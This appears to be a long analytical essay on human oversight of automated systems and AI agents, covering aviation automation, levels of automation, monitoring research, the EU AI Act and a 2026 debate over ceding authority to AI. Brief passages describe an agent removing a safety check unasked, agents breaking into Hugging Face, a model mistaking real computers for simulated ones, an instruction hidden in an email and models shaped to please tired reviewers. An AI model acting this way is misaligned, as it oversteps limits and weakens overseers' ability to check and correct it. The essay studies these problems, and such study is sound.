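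Aviation has a longer record. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study of airline pilots that found cockpit automation had left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Billings gave much the same abilities as reasons for keeping pilots.

People expect something similar from workplace agents, but that isn't evidence that it has happened. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to generate 8,356 risk scenarios for computer-based jobs. In their collection, which also included a few hundred real incidents, 21.3% of scenarios involved workers losing skills or the ability to oversee the agent. Workers in ten of the occupations found a sample of the generated scenarios plausible. The skill and oversight risks were mostly associated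 with agents that assist workers rather than replace them, which makes sense because workers who have been replaced no longer have skills to lose in that job. Keeping people in their jobs therefore doesn't by itself preserve their skills.

### Whether lost skills matter

Many skills have disappeared without much harm. Few engineers can use a slide rule, and nobody thinks bridges are worse as a result. If a tool is always available, what matters is how well people perform with it. On this view, the colonoscopy study measured the wrong thing, since a hospital that owns the AI can use it on every patient.

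People may not lose a skill when a machine helps them with it. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, that found calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Anyone who predicts that people generally get worse at whatever a machine helps them with has to explain these results.

People have to correct AI more often than they correct a calculator. A calculator is so reliable that its user doesn't need to check the arithmetic, only to know which sum to do. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the reviewer from the earlier example, who fixes 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right answers, raises accuracy to about 87%. If the reviewer loses skill and fixes only 20% of errors, accuracy falls to about 84%, slightly below what the AI achieves alone. Lost skill therefore does the most damage when an AI is good enough for people to depend on but still wrong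 often enough to need correcting.

"Always available" is also a hard condition to meet. Providers retire models, networks fail, and an organisation may have to switch off an agent that misbehaves. A clinic whose doctors can no longer find adenomas without AI has to postpone procedures when the system is down. That may be acceptable for routine screening, but an airliner's crew can't postpone the landing when the automation fails.

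Some evidence suggests that expertise still helps when people work with agents. In its study of coding sessions, Anthropic had a model rate how much each user knew about the task. There was solid evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. The agent also did more work per request for more expert users, taking about twelve actions instead of five.

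The useful expertise was mostly knowledge of the problem rather than of programming. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who knows which rules a reconciliation script must follow can direct the agent well without knowing how to write the script. This counts against Cooley's view that planning can't be separated from doing, at least for people who learned their field before they had an agent. But the accountant learned accountancy by doing accounts, and an agent can now do much of that work too.

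These figures need some caution because a model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar value, which removes some other explanations but not this one.

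Other studies have found the largest gains among beginners. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which generative AI raised the output of novice customer-support staff by roughly 30% or more. The results are compatible, because an AI can bring a beginner closer to an expert on routine enquiries while experts keep their advantage on unusual ones. But they give employers an incentive to neglect training. Beginners with AI are cheap and productive now, and the harm from not training them appears only years later, when the company needs people who can tell that the AI is wrong.

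Organisations can keep some tasks for practice, as airlines do when they make pilots fly by hand. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients with AI and 26% without it, and a hospital turns the AI off for one procedure in ten. Among 1,000 patients, about four would have adenomas that the doctors miss but would have found with the AI. Those misses are a pure loss under the comparison rule. Under the skill rule, they are a trade-off for having doctors who can work without the system and notice its mistakes, though the patients haven't agreed to that trade-off.

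A better design might avoid most of the loss. The software could wait a few seconds before marking a growth, so that the doctor can look for it first and then see at once if they missed it. Similarly, a radiologist could record an opinion before seeing the AI's, and a junior programmer could sketch a solution before asking for one. This would add time to every case, and an employer who bought the AI to save time may be reluctant to accept that.

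## Who has the final say: command, approval and override

Dividing a job between a person and a machine doesn't settle which one has the final say. A pilot who turns on the autopilot is still in command, in Billings's sense, because the pilot can redirect it, overrule it or switch it off. Engineers have built this authority into machines in several ways, and the designs differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

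### Ten levels of automation

By the 1970s, undersea work was taking divers close to the limits of what a human body can stand, and no robot could yet do the work alone. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed ways for a distant operator and a computer to share control of an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms. In a prototype from their MIT laboratory, the operator guided an arm through unscrewing a nut, saved the routine and ran it with one button. The operator took the arm back from the computer by pulling on the control stick.

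The report became famous for its scale of ten levels of automation. The table paraphrases a version that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000 and adds what each level could mean for the retailer's refund agent.

| Level | What the computer does | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Staff read each complaint and decide |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Lists refund, replacement, voucher and refusal |
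| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Offers refund or replacement |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends a refund |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Pays when a supervisor clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it in time | Pays after an hour unless a supervisor cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Pays and notifies the supervisor |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Pays and keeps a log |
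| 9 | Acts, and decides whether to report | Pays and mentions only what it judges important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | Pays, and nobody can intervene |

The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the supervisor doesn't respond. A level 5 agent needs the supervisor's consent before it acts, whereas a level 6 agent goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes the action. If the supervisor is at lunch, the level 5 agent does nothing and the level 6 agent carries out everything it has proposed.

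Suppose the agent proposes 100 refunds in a morning, five of them wrong. The supervisor has time to check 60 and judges them all correctly. On average, the 40 unchecked refunds include two wrong ones. Under the consent rule, 40 customers wait, and the retailer owes 38 of them money. Under the veto rule, those 38 get their money on time, but the retailer also pays two refunds it doesn't owe. A shop would probably accept that, but a pharmacy that dispenses strong painkillers might well prefer to keep 38 people waiting rather than give the drugs to two people who shouldn't have them.

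### Limits that a pilot can push through

Designers can also give the machine the power to overrule the person. On an Airbus A320, computers sit between the pilot's stick and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. In normal operation, these computers stop the aircraft from banking past 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity) or stalling, however the pilot moves the stick. On a Boeing 777, by contrast, the control wheel pushes back if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by using more force.

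Airbus's hard limits have an advantage in an emergency, because a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back at once without judging how much the wings will take. Boeing's soft limits fit better with Billings's axiom that whoever answers for the flight must command it. Their supporters often cite the China Airlines 747 that fell out of control near San Francisco in 1985. Its crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, twice the load its designers had allowed for, which bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail. Everyone on board survived. With a hard limit, the crew couldn't have pulled that hard. The example isn't decisive, though, because a hard limit on bank angle might also have prevented the roll that started the dive.

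Hard limits also depend on the sensors that feed them. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the stall protection dropped out, which returned full authority to the pilots when they were least able to use it. They didn't understand what was happening and stalled the aircraft, which fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

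AI systems have both hard and soft limits. A coding agent might refuse to delete a company's live database, or it might require the user to type the database's name first, a soft limit like Boeing's heavy wheel. When a language model refuses a request, it places a hard limit on its user. An Airbus pilot can look up the 67-degree bank limit in a manual, but a language model's user, even after reading the developer's policy, usually has to find out by trial exactly which requests the model will refuse.

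### Control as a second dimension

The ten levels imply that a machine can do more only if the person controls less. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this trade-off, which he admits repeating in his own textbook. He treats automation and human control as two separate scales, so a design can be high or low on each. A piano player controls nearly everything, while a driver has no control over an airbag because it has to inflate before anyone could react. For complex, poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both automation and human control.

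A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure and steadies the picture, which photographers once had to learn to do by hand. But the user decides where to point it and when to press the button, and can tap the screen to focus on a different face. This automation has given most people more control over their pictures, because bad exposure ruins far fewer of them.

The camera works so well partly because the decisions it automates are rarely the ones the user cares about. The result also appears within a second, anyone can judge it at a glance, and the user can easily delete a bad picture.

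An agent that works unattended for hours has few of these advantages. Suppose a programmer asks one to make a shop's website faster and goes to bed. By morning it has changed 60 files and the site is twice as fast, partly because the agent removed a check that stopped customers from accidentally ordering the same item twice. The programmer hadn't thought to mention the check. Whether it mattered was part of the question of what "better" meant for this shop, and the agent decided it while the programmer slept, during a job that seemed technical.

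The programmer still has a lot of control in one sense. If the agent worked on a separate copy of the code, the programmer can discard the whole night's work, as a photographer deletes a picture. But reviewing 60 files takes much longer than glancing at a photograph, and accepting them unread means accepting decisions the programmer doesn't know about. If the agent had been emailing customers overnight, the programmer couldn't take the emails back. Shneiderman is right that automation and control can rise together, but in long unattended jobs this happens mainly when the agent produces drafts that somebody can check in reasonable time.

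Shneiderman's framework also allows for the possibility of too much automation or too much human control. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. The designers believed it couldn't fail, so they left it out of the manual and pilots received no training in overriding it. Two crashes killed 346 people. In the second, the crew cut the power to the motor that was pushing the nose down, but apparently couldn't turn the back-up wheel by hand against the force of the air. So even when an override is available, it may not work at the speed the machine has already reached. To prevent excessive human control, Shneiderman approves of ignition locks that deliberately take a decision away from the operator by stopping drunk drivers from starting their cars.

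Other critics object to the levels themselves. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) points out that "autonomy" has two meanings. A machine may be self-sufficient, able to manage without help, or self-directed, free from outside control. It can be one without being the other. NASA's engineers micromanaged the early Mars rovers because a mistake would have been so expensive, even though the rovers could have done more alone. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. The overnight agent is arguably an example, because it is good enough at programming but not at knowing what the shop needs.

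Bradshaw and colleagues also object that one job contains many functions, often running at once, and that control can be divided differently for each. The refund agent may read email at level 10, because nobody checks which messages it opens, while it pays refunds at level 5. A single number for the whole agent would hide who controls the refunds, which is the part that matters. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had similarly called the levels unproductive as a basis for planning new systems and told the military to stop debating their definitions.

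Some researchers also question whether the levels predict what people do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors, agree with David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people had taken the list. It is still a convenient way to describe who authorises a single action, and the rest of this section uses it roughly that way.

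### Machines that act faster than people can judge

Approval and veto are both useless if they come too late. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, expected this to become normal with machines that learn. He was writing about draughts (checkers) programs that adjusted how they weighed each move after studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it, using tactics that person hadn't foreseen.

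Wiener granted that people might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but he worried that they might not understand it until long after the machine had finished. Human control is a feedback process in which a person sees what is happening, judges it and acts. Each step takes time, so the action can come too late to have any effect, as when a driver brakes after the car has hit a wall.

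Having the power to act isn't enough either, because someone with a working switch may not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but whose brain receives no signal of their position, so the patient falls over. The same problem can arise when no split-second decision is needed. In Wiener's example of a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, the owner goes bankrupt because he finds out about the unsold bottles six months too late. OpenAI was in a similar position during the week before it learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

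Speed alone doesn't put a machine out of control. An airbag inflates faster than anyone can judge, but we don't usually think of it as out of control, because engineers decided beforehand when it should inflate and tested it thoroughly. Wiener's argument applies to machines that are fast and can also work out strategies nobody examined in advance. He concluded that if people can't interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

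Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting a machine to be both clever and obedient. He compared it to slaveholders wanting slaves who were intelligent enough to be useful but also completely subservient, which he thought was impossible. A clever Greek slave, for example, must often have ended up managing his Roman master. The comparison may not hold for a machine that has no wishes of its own to set against its owner's. Even then, a supervisor who depends on an agent's summaries to know what it is doing is in something like the Roman's position.

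Step-by-step approval becomes impractical when an agent acts faster than a person can review its actions. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 10 seconds to review each one. Each hour of the agent's work then takes 100 minutes to review, so after an eight-hour day the reviewer is more than five hours behind. If the agent has to wait for each approval, it slows to at most 360 actions an hour and the reviewer does nothing else all day. Ten seconds is also very little time to understand a change to a program.

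A reviewer has more time for each action if only some actions need approval. Much of a coding agent's work is reading files and searching, which changes nothing. If one action in ten alters something, the reviewer has 60 to check each hour and can spend half a minute on each. But someone has to decide in advance which actions need approval, and several steps that each looked harmless can together cause harm.

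### How people supervise agents in practice

Users of coding agents seem to have worked some of this out for themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervised Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the product asks the user to approve each action, which is level 5, but users can switch on automatic approval instead. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

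Interruptions also rose with experience, which suggests that people don't stop supervising as they get used to the agent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

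This is plausible, and it amounts to a move from consent towards veto, though the agent doesn't wait for an objection before acting. By the time the user interrupts, the action that alarmed them has usually happened, so the interruption prevents only the next one. That matters little when the action is easy to undo, as in programming, but much more when the agent is sending money.

The evidence for continued supervision has some gaps. Both figures are averages, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the people who interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, which need more correcting. And users don't interrupt only to stop a mistake. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Nobody measured how many harmful actions users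 failed to interrupt, which would be the best indication of whether they were in control.

Most turns were short enough to watch, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. At 600 actions an hour, a 45-minute turn would contain 450 actions.

The agent also hands decisions back to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Stopping to ask helps with Wiener's problem because it can alert a person who has stopped watching that there is a decision to make. It works only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, so the overnight agent would have asked before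 removing the check on duplicate orders only if it had identified that the check might matter.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. If that held for the agent with 600 actions an hour, a reviewer would have about five irreversible actions to approve an hour and could spend two minutes on each. A model produced these figures by classifying each action in isolation, and it tended to overestimate human involvement. Even so, requiring consent looks feasible for the few irreversible actions, though not for every action.

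Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, arguing that this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in less friction. But the number of approvals involved supports the advice, and people who must click "approve" hundreds of times a day will probably stop reading what they approve.

### Responsive to reasons and traceable to a person

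If clicking "approve" doesn't guarantee control, being in command must depend on something else. Philosophers have tried to identify it in the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it precisely. According to *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022), the term is supposed to specify the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, where a machine does something and no moral agent is responsible for it.

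The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018. The first, which they call tracking, is that a system must respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. One of their examples is an image classifier that failed this condition even though it told wolves from huskies almost perfectly. Researchers found that it relied on the snow in the background rather than on the animals.

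Their second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also appreciate that others can legitimately hold them responsible for the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's problem, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Nobody is in control in this case because neither the programmers nor the commander meet both requirements.

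Neither condition requires anyone to be watching, so a weapon or an agent could run unsupervised for hours and still be under meaningful control. A bored employee who approves every action, however, might have no meaningful control at all. The camera and the airbag fit this account rather well.

The retailer can test its refund agent for tracking by changing one fact at a time. The decision should change if a customer's photograph shows an intact mug instead of a broken one, but not if the customer writes in bad English instead of good. Language models have an advantage over older machines here, because staff can tell them the reasons behind a rule, for instance that the shop replaces medical supplies immediately because someone may need them that night. They also have a weakness of their own, which is that they can respond to the wrong person's reasons, for instance by obeying an instruction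 hidden in a fraudster's email. Claude Mythos 5 failed in another way when it mistook real computers for simulated ones and so missed the reason to leave them alone.

The tracing condition is harder to satisfy. The model's developer knows how it trained the model but doesn't know about this shop. The retailer's engineers know which tools the agent can use, but perhaps not how easily a stranger's email can mislead it. The manager who approved the project may know neither. The support worker who handles angry customers gets blamed for decisions they had no say in.

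How serious this is depends on how much a person has to understand. If they must know why the model produces each answer, nobody can meet the condition for any large language model. That seems too strict, since a captain can command an airliner without knowing how every circuit works. If they must know what the agent can reach, how often it goes wrong in this job and what the worst outcome would be, a competent manager could learn that about a refund agent with a $50 limit. That manager could hardly learn it about an agent with open access to the company's computers and a vague goal. So the tracing condition gives an organisation a reason to narrow an agent's job until somebody understands the agent well enough to answer for it.

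The account leaves open whose reasons count when the retailer wants fewer refunds and the customer wants fairness, and how reliably a system must track those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful control can still do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and is therefore to blame.

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

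European law has its own list of what a person in control must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Software that screens job applications is one such system. Under Article 14, the recruiter who oversees it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
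- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

These abilities must be proportionate to the circumstances. Article 26 separately requires the employer to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

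The Act generally leaves open whether a system should wait for consent or act unless someone vetoes it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

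None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for recruitment and the other listed areas in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The article's list of what an overseer needs is sensible, but much harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose the recruiter has to process 200 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each, including reading the software's recommendation. The recruiter has the authority to override it, but each override takes perhaps ten minutes to justify, and the manager asks why the queue is growing. The recruiter can formally do everything on the list, but the workload and the manager's pressure make it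 hard to do in practice.

If the software then turns out to have rejected qualified women for months, the employer will probably blame the person overseeing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the Air France crash of 2009, after which public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the design, which had left them in control of a confusing aircraft without warning.

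A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 is a more difficult case. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. Elish's objection is strongest when the overseer couldn't have prevented the harm. But investigators found that the driver had been watching a video on a phone, and an attentive driver could probably have braked in time.

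Billings held operators responsible for the result, but thought they must also have the authority to control it. Elish describes what happens when an organisation gives them the responsibility without the authority. A fair rule would hold overseers responsible only for what they had the time, information and authority to change, and hold whoever designed the job responsible for the rest. Under that rule, the employer who set the recruiter's quota of 200 would bear much of the responsibility.

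### Whether people should keep command when machines decide better

All of this assumes that people should have the final say. Billings thought so partly because automation failed in ways that only a person could fix. This reason weakens as machines improve, and in November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether this reason will eventually disappear.

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. On this view, once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to driving. If human drivers kill 100 people a year on a road network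 and automated cars would kill 20, keeping people at the wheel results in 80 more deaths a year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. Mills notes that Amodei also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they decide worse. Executives at other companies objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future "a terrible sales pitch".

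Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by its report. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his argument at length. He doubts the claim, made by defenders of autocracy since ancient times, that autocracy makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Even if the claim were true, he thinks people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and that the same goes for government by AI. He distinguishes government by AI from letting an AI system do a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

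The distinction is a good one, and it explains why the driving comparison persuades people. Everybody agrees that fewer road deaths are better, and the passenger in an automated car still chooses where to go. But people disagree about how a country should divide its money between schools and pensions, so saying that an AI would decide this "better" assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Amodei's argument is stronger still, because it would apply even if everyone agreed on the goal.

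It becomes less clear when tasks add up. Suppose a government uses an AI system to decide 10,000 disability claims a month. Each decision is a task, and the system may well make fewer mistakes than overworked officials. But together the decisions determine how generous the country is to disabled people, and a slight change in how the system applies an ambiguous rule could change whether thousands of families qualify. Ministers could still change the rule, but they would first have to notice the shift, which is Wiener's problem again on a scale of months. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who similarly fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics well enough to know what is going on.

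Life-critical decisions can also combine prediction with value judgement. An AI might predict better than any doctor which of two patients is more likely to survive on the last free ventilator. But better predictions don't determine whether the hospital should save the likelier survivor, the younger patient or the one who arrived first.

People also have a practical reason to keep command for longer than an AI's average performance might suggest. An AI's record covers only the kinds of cases people have already seen, and a mistaken handover does the most damage when it cannot be reversed. A city that licenses automated cars for two years at a time can reverse its decision, but less easily once nobody under 40 knows how to drive. The case for giving up a decision is therefore stronger when people can still do the job themselves than when the arrangement is reversible only on paper. The drawback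 of keeping command is that people will sometimes overrule a machine that was right, and in automated driving this could eventually cause too many deaths to defend.

Castro suspects that the executives differ less in practice than in their rhetoric. Amodei made a similar complaint about his rivals, accusing some of them of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. One could ask whether Anthropic's own practice matches its rhetoric. Amodei wrote that it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, and that society may want limits on AI that improves itself. The Straits Times points out that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. That figure doesn't show who decides what the next model should be. People could keep deciding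 what to build after they stop writing the code, as they mostly do in the coding sessions Anthropic has studied, but Amodei didn't say where the limit should lie.

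## Monitoring a machine and predicting what it will do

To stop or overrule a machine in time, a person must first notice that something is wrong. Someone who drives the same car every day will notice a worn wheel bearing because the car hums at a speed where it used to be quiet, while a passenger who hears the same hum thinks nothing of it. The driver notices the fault by comparing the car with a mental model of how it normally behaves, as Billings wanted pilots to do with their automation.

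Operators can doubt an automated system even when it is working properly. Billings reported that the automation in some high-performance aircraft levelled off at the altitude the pilot had selected, but approached it so fast that pilots doubted it would stop. When they tried to slow the climb, they switched off the function that would have levelled the aircraft. Billings concluded that automation must be predictable and also look predictable to its operators.

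Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. When one of the four engines on the China Airlines 747 lost power near San Francisco, the autopilot held the left wing down to keep the aircraft on course. The instruments showed that the autopilot was working at its limits, but the crew missed this. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived out of control.

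### Billings on machines that adapt

Billings gave artificial intelligence only a few paragraphs in 1991. He thought it exciting but poorly understood, and expected it to enter cockpits slowly, starting with jobs such as managing an electronic library. Decision-making systems, he wrote, "should probably not be adaptable", because adapting would make them harder to predict. He acknowledged that captains already fly with inexperienced copilots who learn on the job, but thought a captain would have less confidence in a machine whose inner workings were less clear. Airlines also use training, standard procedures and regular checks to limit how much their pilots' behaviour varies, and Billings wanted comparable limits on machines.

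Machine learning conflicts directly with this advice, because the system gets its behaviour by adapting to data. How much the conflict matters to an operator depends on when the learning happens.

Many systems stop learning before release, when the developer fixes the model's weights. An image classifier of this kind will normally give the same answer to the same picture in March and in June, so its users can learn how it behaves, including the mistakes it tends to make. This addresses much of Billings's concern, but the range of behaviour is still a problem. He warned that a more intelligent system would have a wider repertoire and would be harder to predict even when it worked exactly as designed, and a large language model has a far wider repertoire than anything he had seen.

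A system that learns during use creates a different problem, because the operator's mental model can go out of date without warning. The retailer's refund agent might keep notes on past complaints. In January it asks every customer who reports a broken mug for a photograph. By March its notes show that supervisors always approve claims under $20, and it stops asking. The model's weights have not changed, but a supervisor who learned how the agent worked in January now relies on a check that no longer happens.

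Many agents fall between the two cases. Their weights stay fixed while they work, but their notes and instructions accumulate, and the provider sometimes replaces the underlying model. The retailer can partly manage these changes by staying on one version for as long as the provider allows, reviewing the agent's notes as carefully as it would review new instructions, and telling supervisors what has changed. It would lose some useful learning, and I suspect few companies would take these steps for $20 refunds.

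### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a machine that never changes can leave its operator unable to supervise it. She was writing mostly about industrial process plants. After such a plant is automated, the operator's only remaining jobs are to watch the automation and to take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Because this skill fades without practice, someone who once ran the plant well but has since only watched it may be a beginner again. They also get control back when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

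Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching the automation lacks that detailed picture and has no time to build it in an emergency.

Bainbridge, citing research from the 1940s, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers might make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

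Bainbridge thought that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator can at most judge whether those decisions seem acceptable, and called checking them "an impossible task".

She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the most investment in operator training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on simulators. Since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, the training should teach general strategies. She also wanted automation to fail obviously. If people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

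The argument takes up only a few pages, and Bainbridge ran no experiment. In a 2017 tribute, also called *Ironies of Automation*, former US accident investigator Barry Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge's paper and argued that later accidents had confirmed her argument. I think the last step of her argument is the weakest, because people can often check an answer they couldn't have produced, such as the solution to a crossword. A programmer can run an agent's code and see whether it works. The step is much stronger when nobody can test the decision before acting on it.

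### Experiments on people who watch machines

The classic experiments on monitoring used machines far simpler than an AI agent. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied how long radar operators could usefully keep watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, and had to respond when it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each later one, so their attention fell quickly and then levelled off. Bainbridge's claim that such monitoring is humanly impossible goes too far, since the volunteers still caught more than 70% of the jumps in the last half hour.

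Half a century later, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) studied complacency, the habit of checking a machine too little because it has worked so far. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. The difference largely disappeared when people had only the gauges to watch, which suggests that complacency is partly a way of coping with too much to do.

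Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested automation bias with 80 students in another simple flight simulation. Some had only the gauges, while others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

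The experiment in which recruiters did worse with a better AI provides similar evidence about AI advice. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick as saying that recruiters with the better AI also did worse than those with no AI.

People can also trust machines too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the AI alone beat roughly three-quarters of them. They gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also didn't account for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information, so when the two agreed, they counted that information twice. An organisation that assumes its staff are complacent and trains them to be more suspicious could make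 the underweighting worse.

### Approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents bring Bainbridge's problems back in a worse form, because overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The user is supposed to supervise the agent while also trying to get a job done. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after enough requests people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. They also fall back on shortcuts that work often enough to become habits. Experienced programmers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

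Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models on signs of users' approval. Tired reviewers are quicker to approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so later versions of a model may produce more of them, making careful review even less likely. This would be a slow version of what Billings feared, with the machine adapting to the weaknesses of the person watching it. The loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues offer no measurements of it.

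They sort their remedies into six groups:

- adding friction at important moments, for instance by having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's
- choosing which actions need approval, and presenting related changes together
- monitoring the reviewers, for instance by checking whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much
- training, including regular practice without AI
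- breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks
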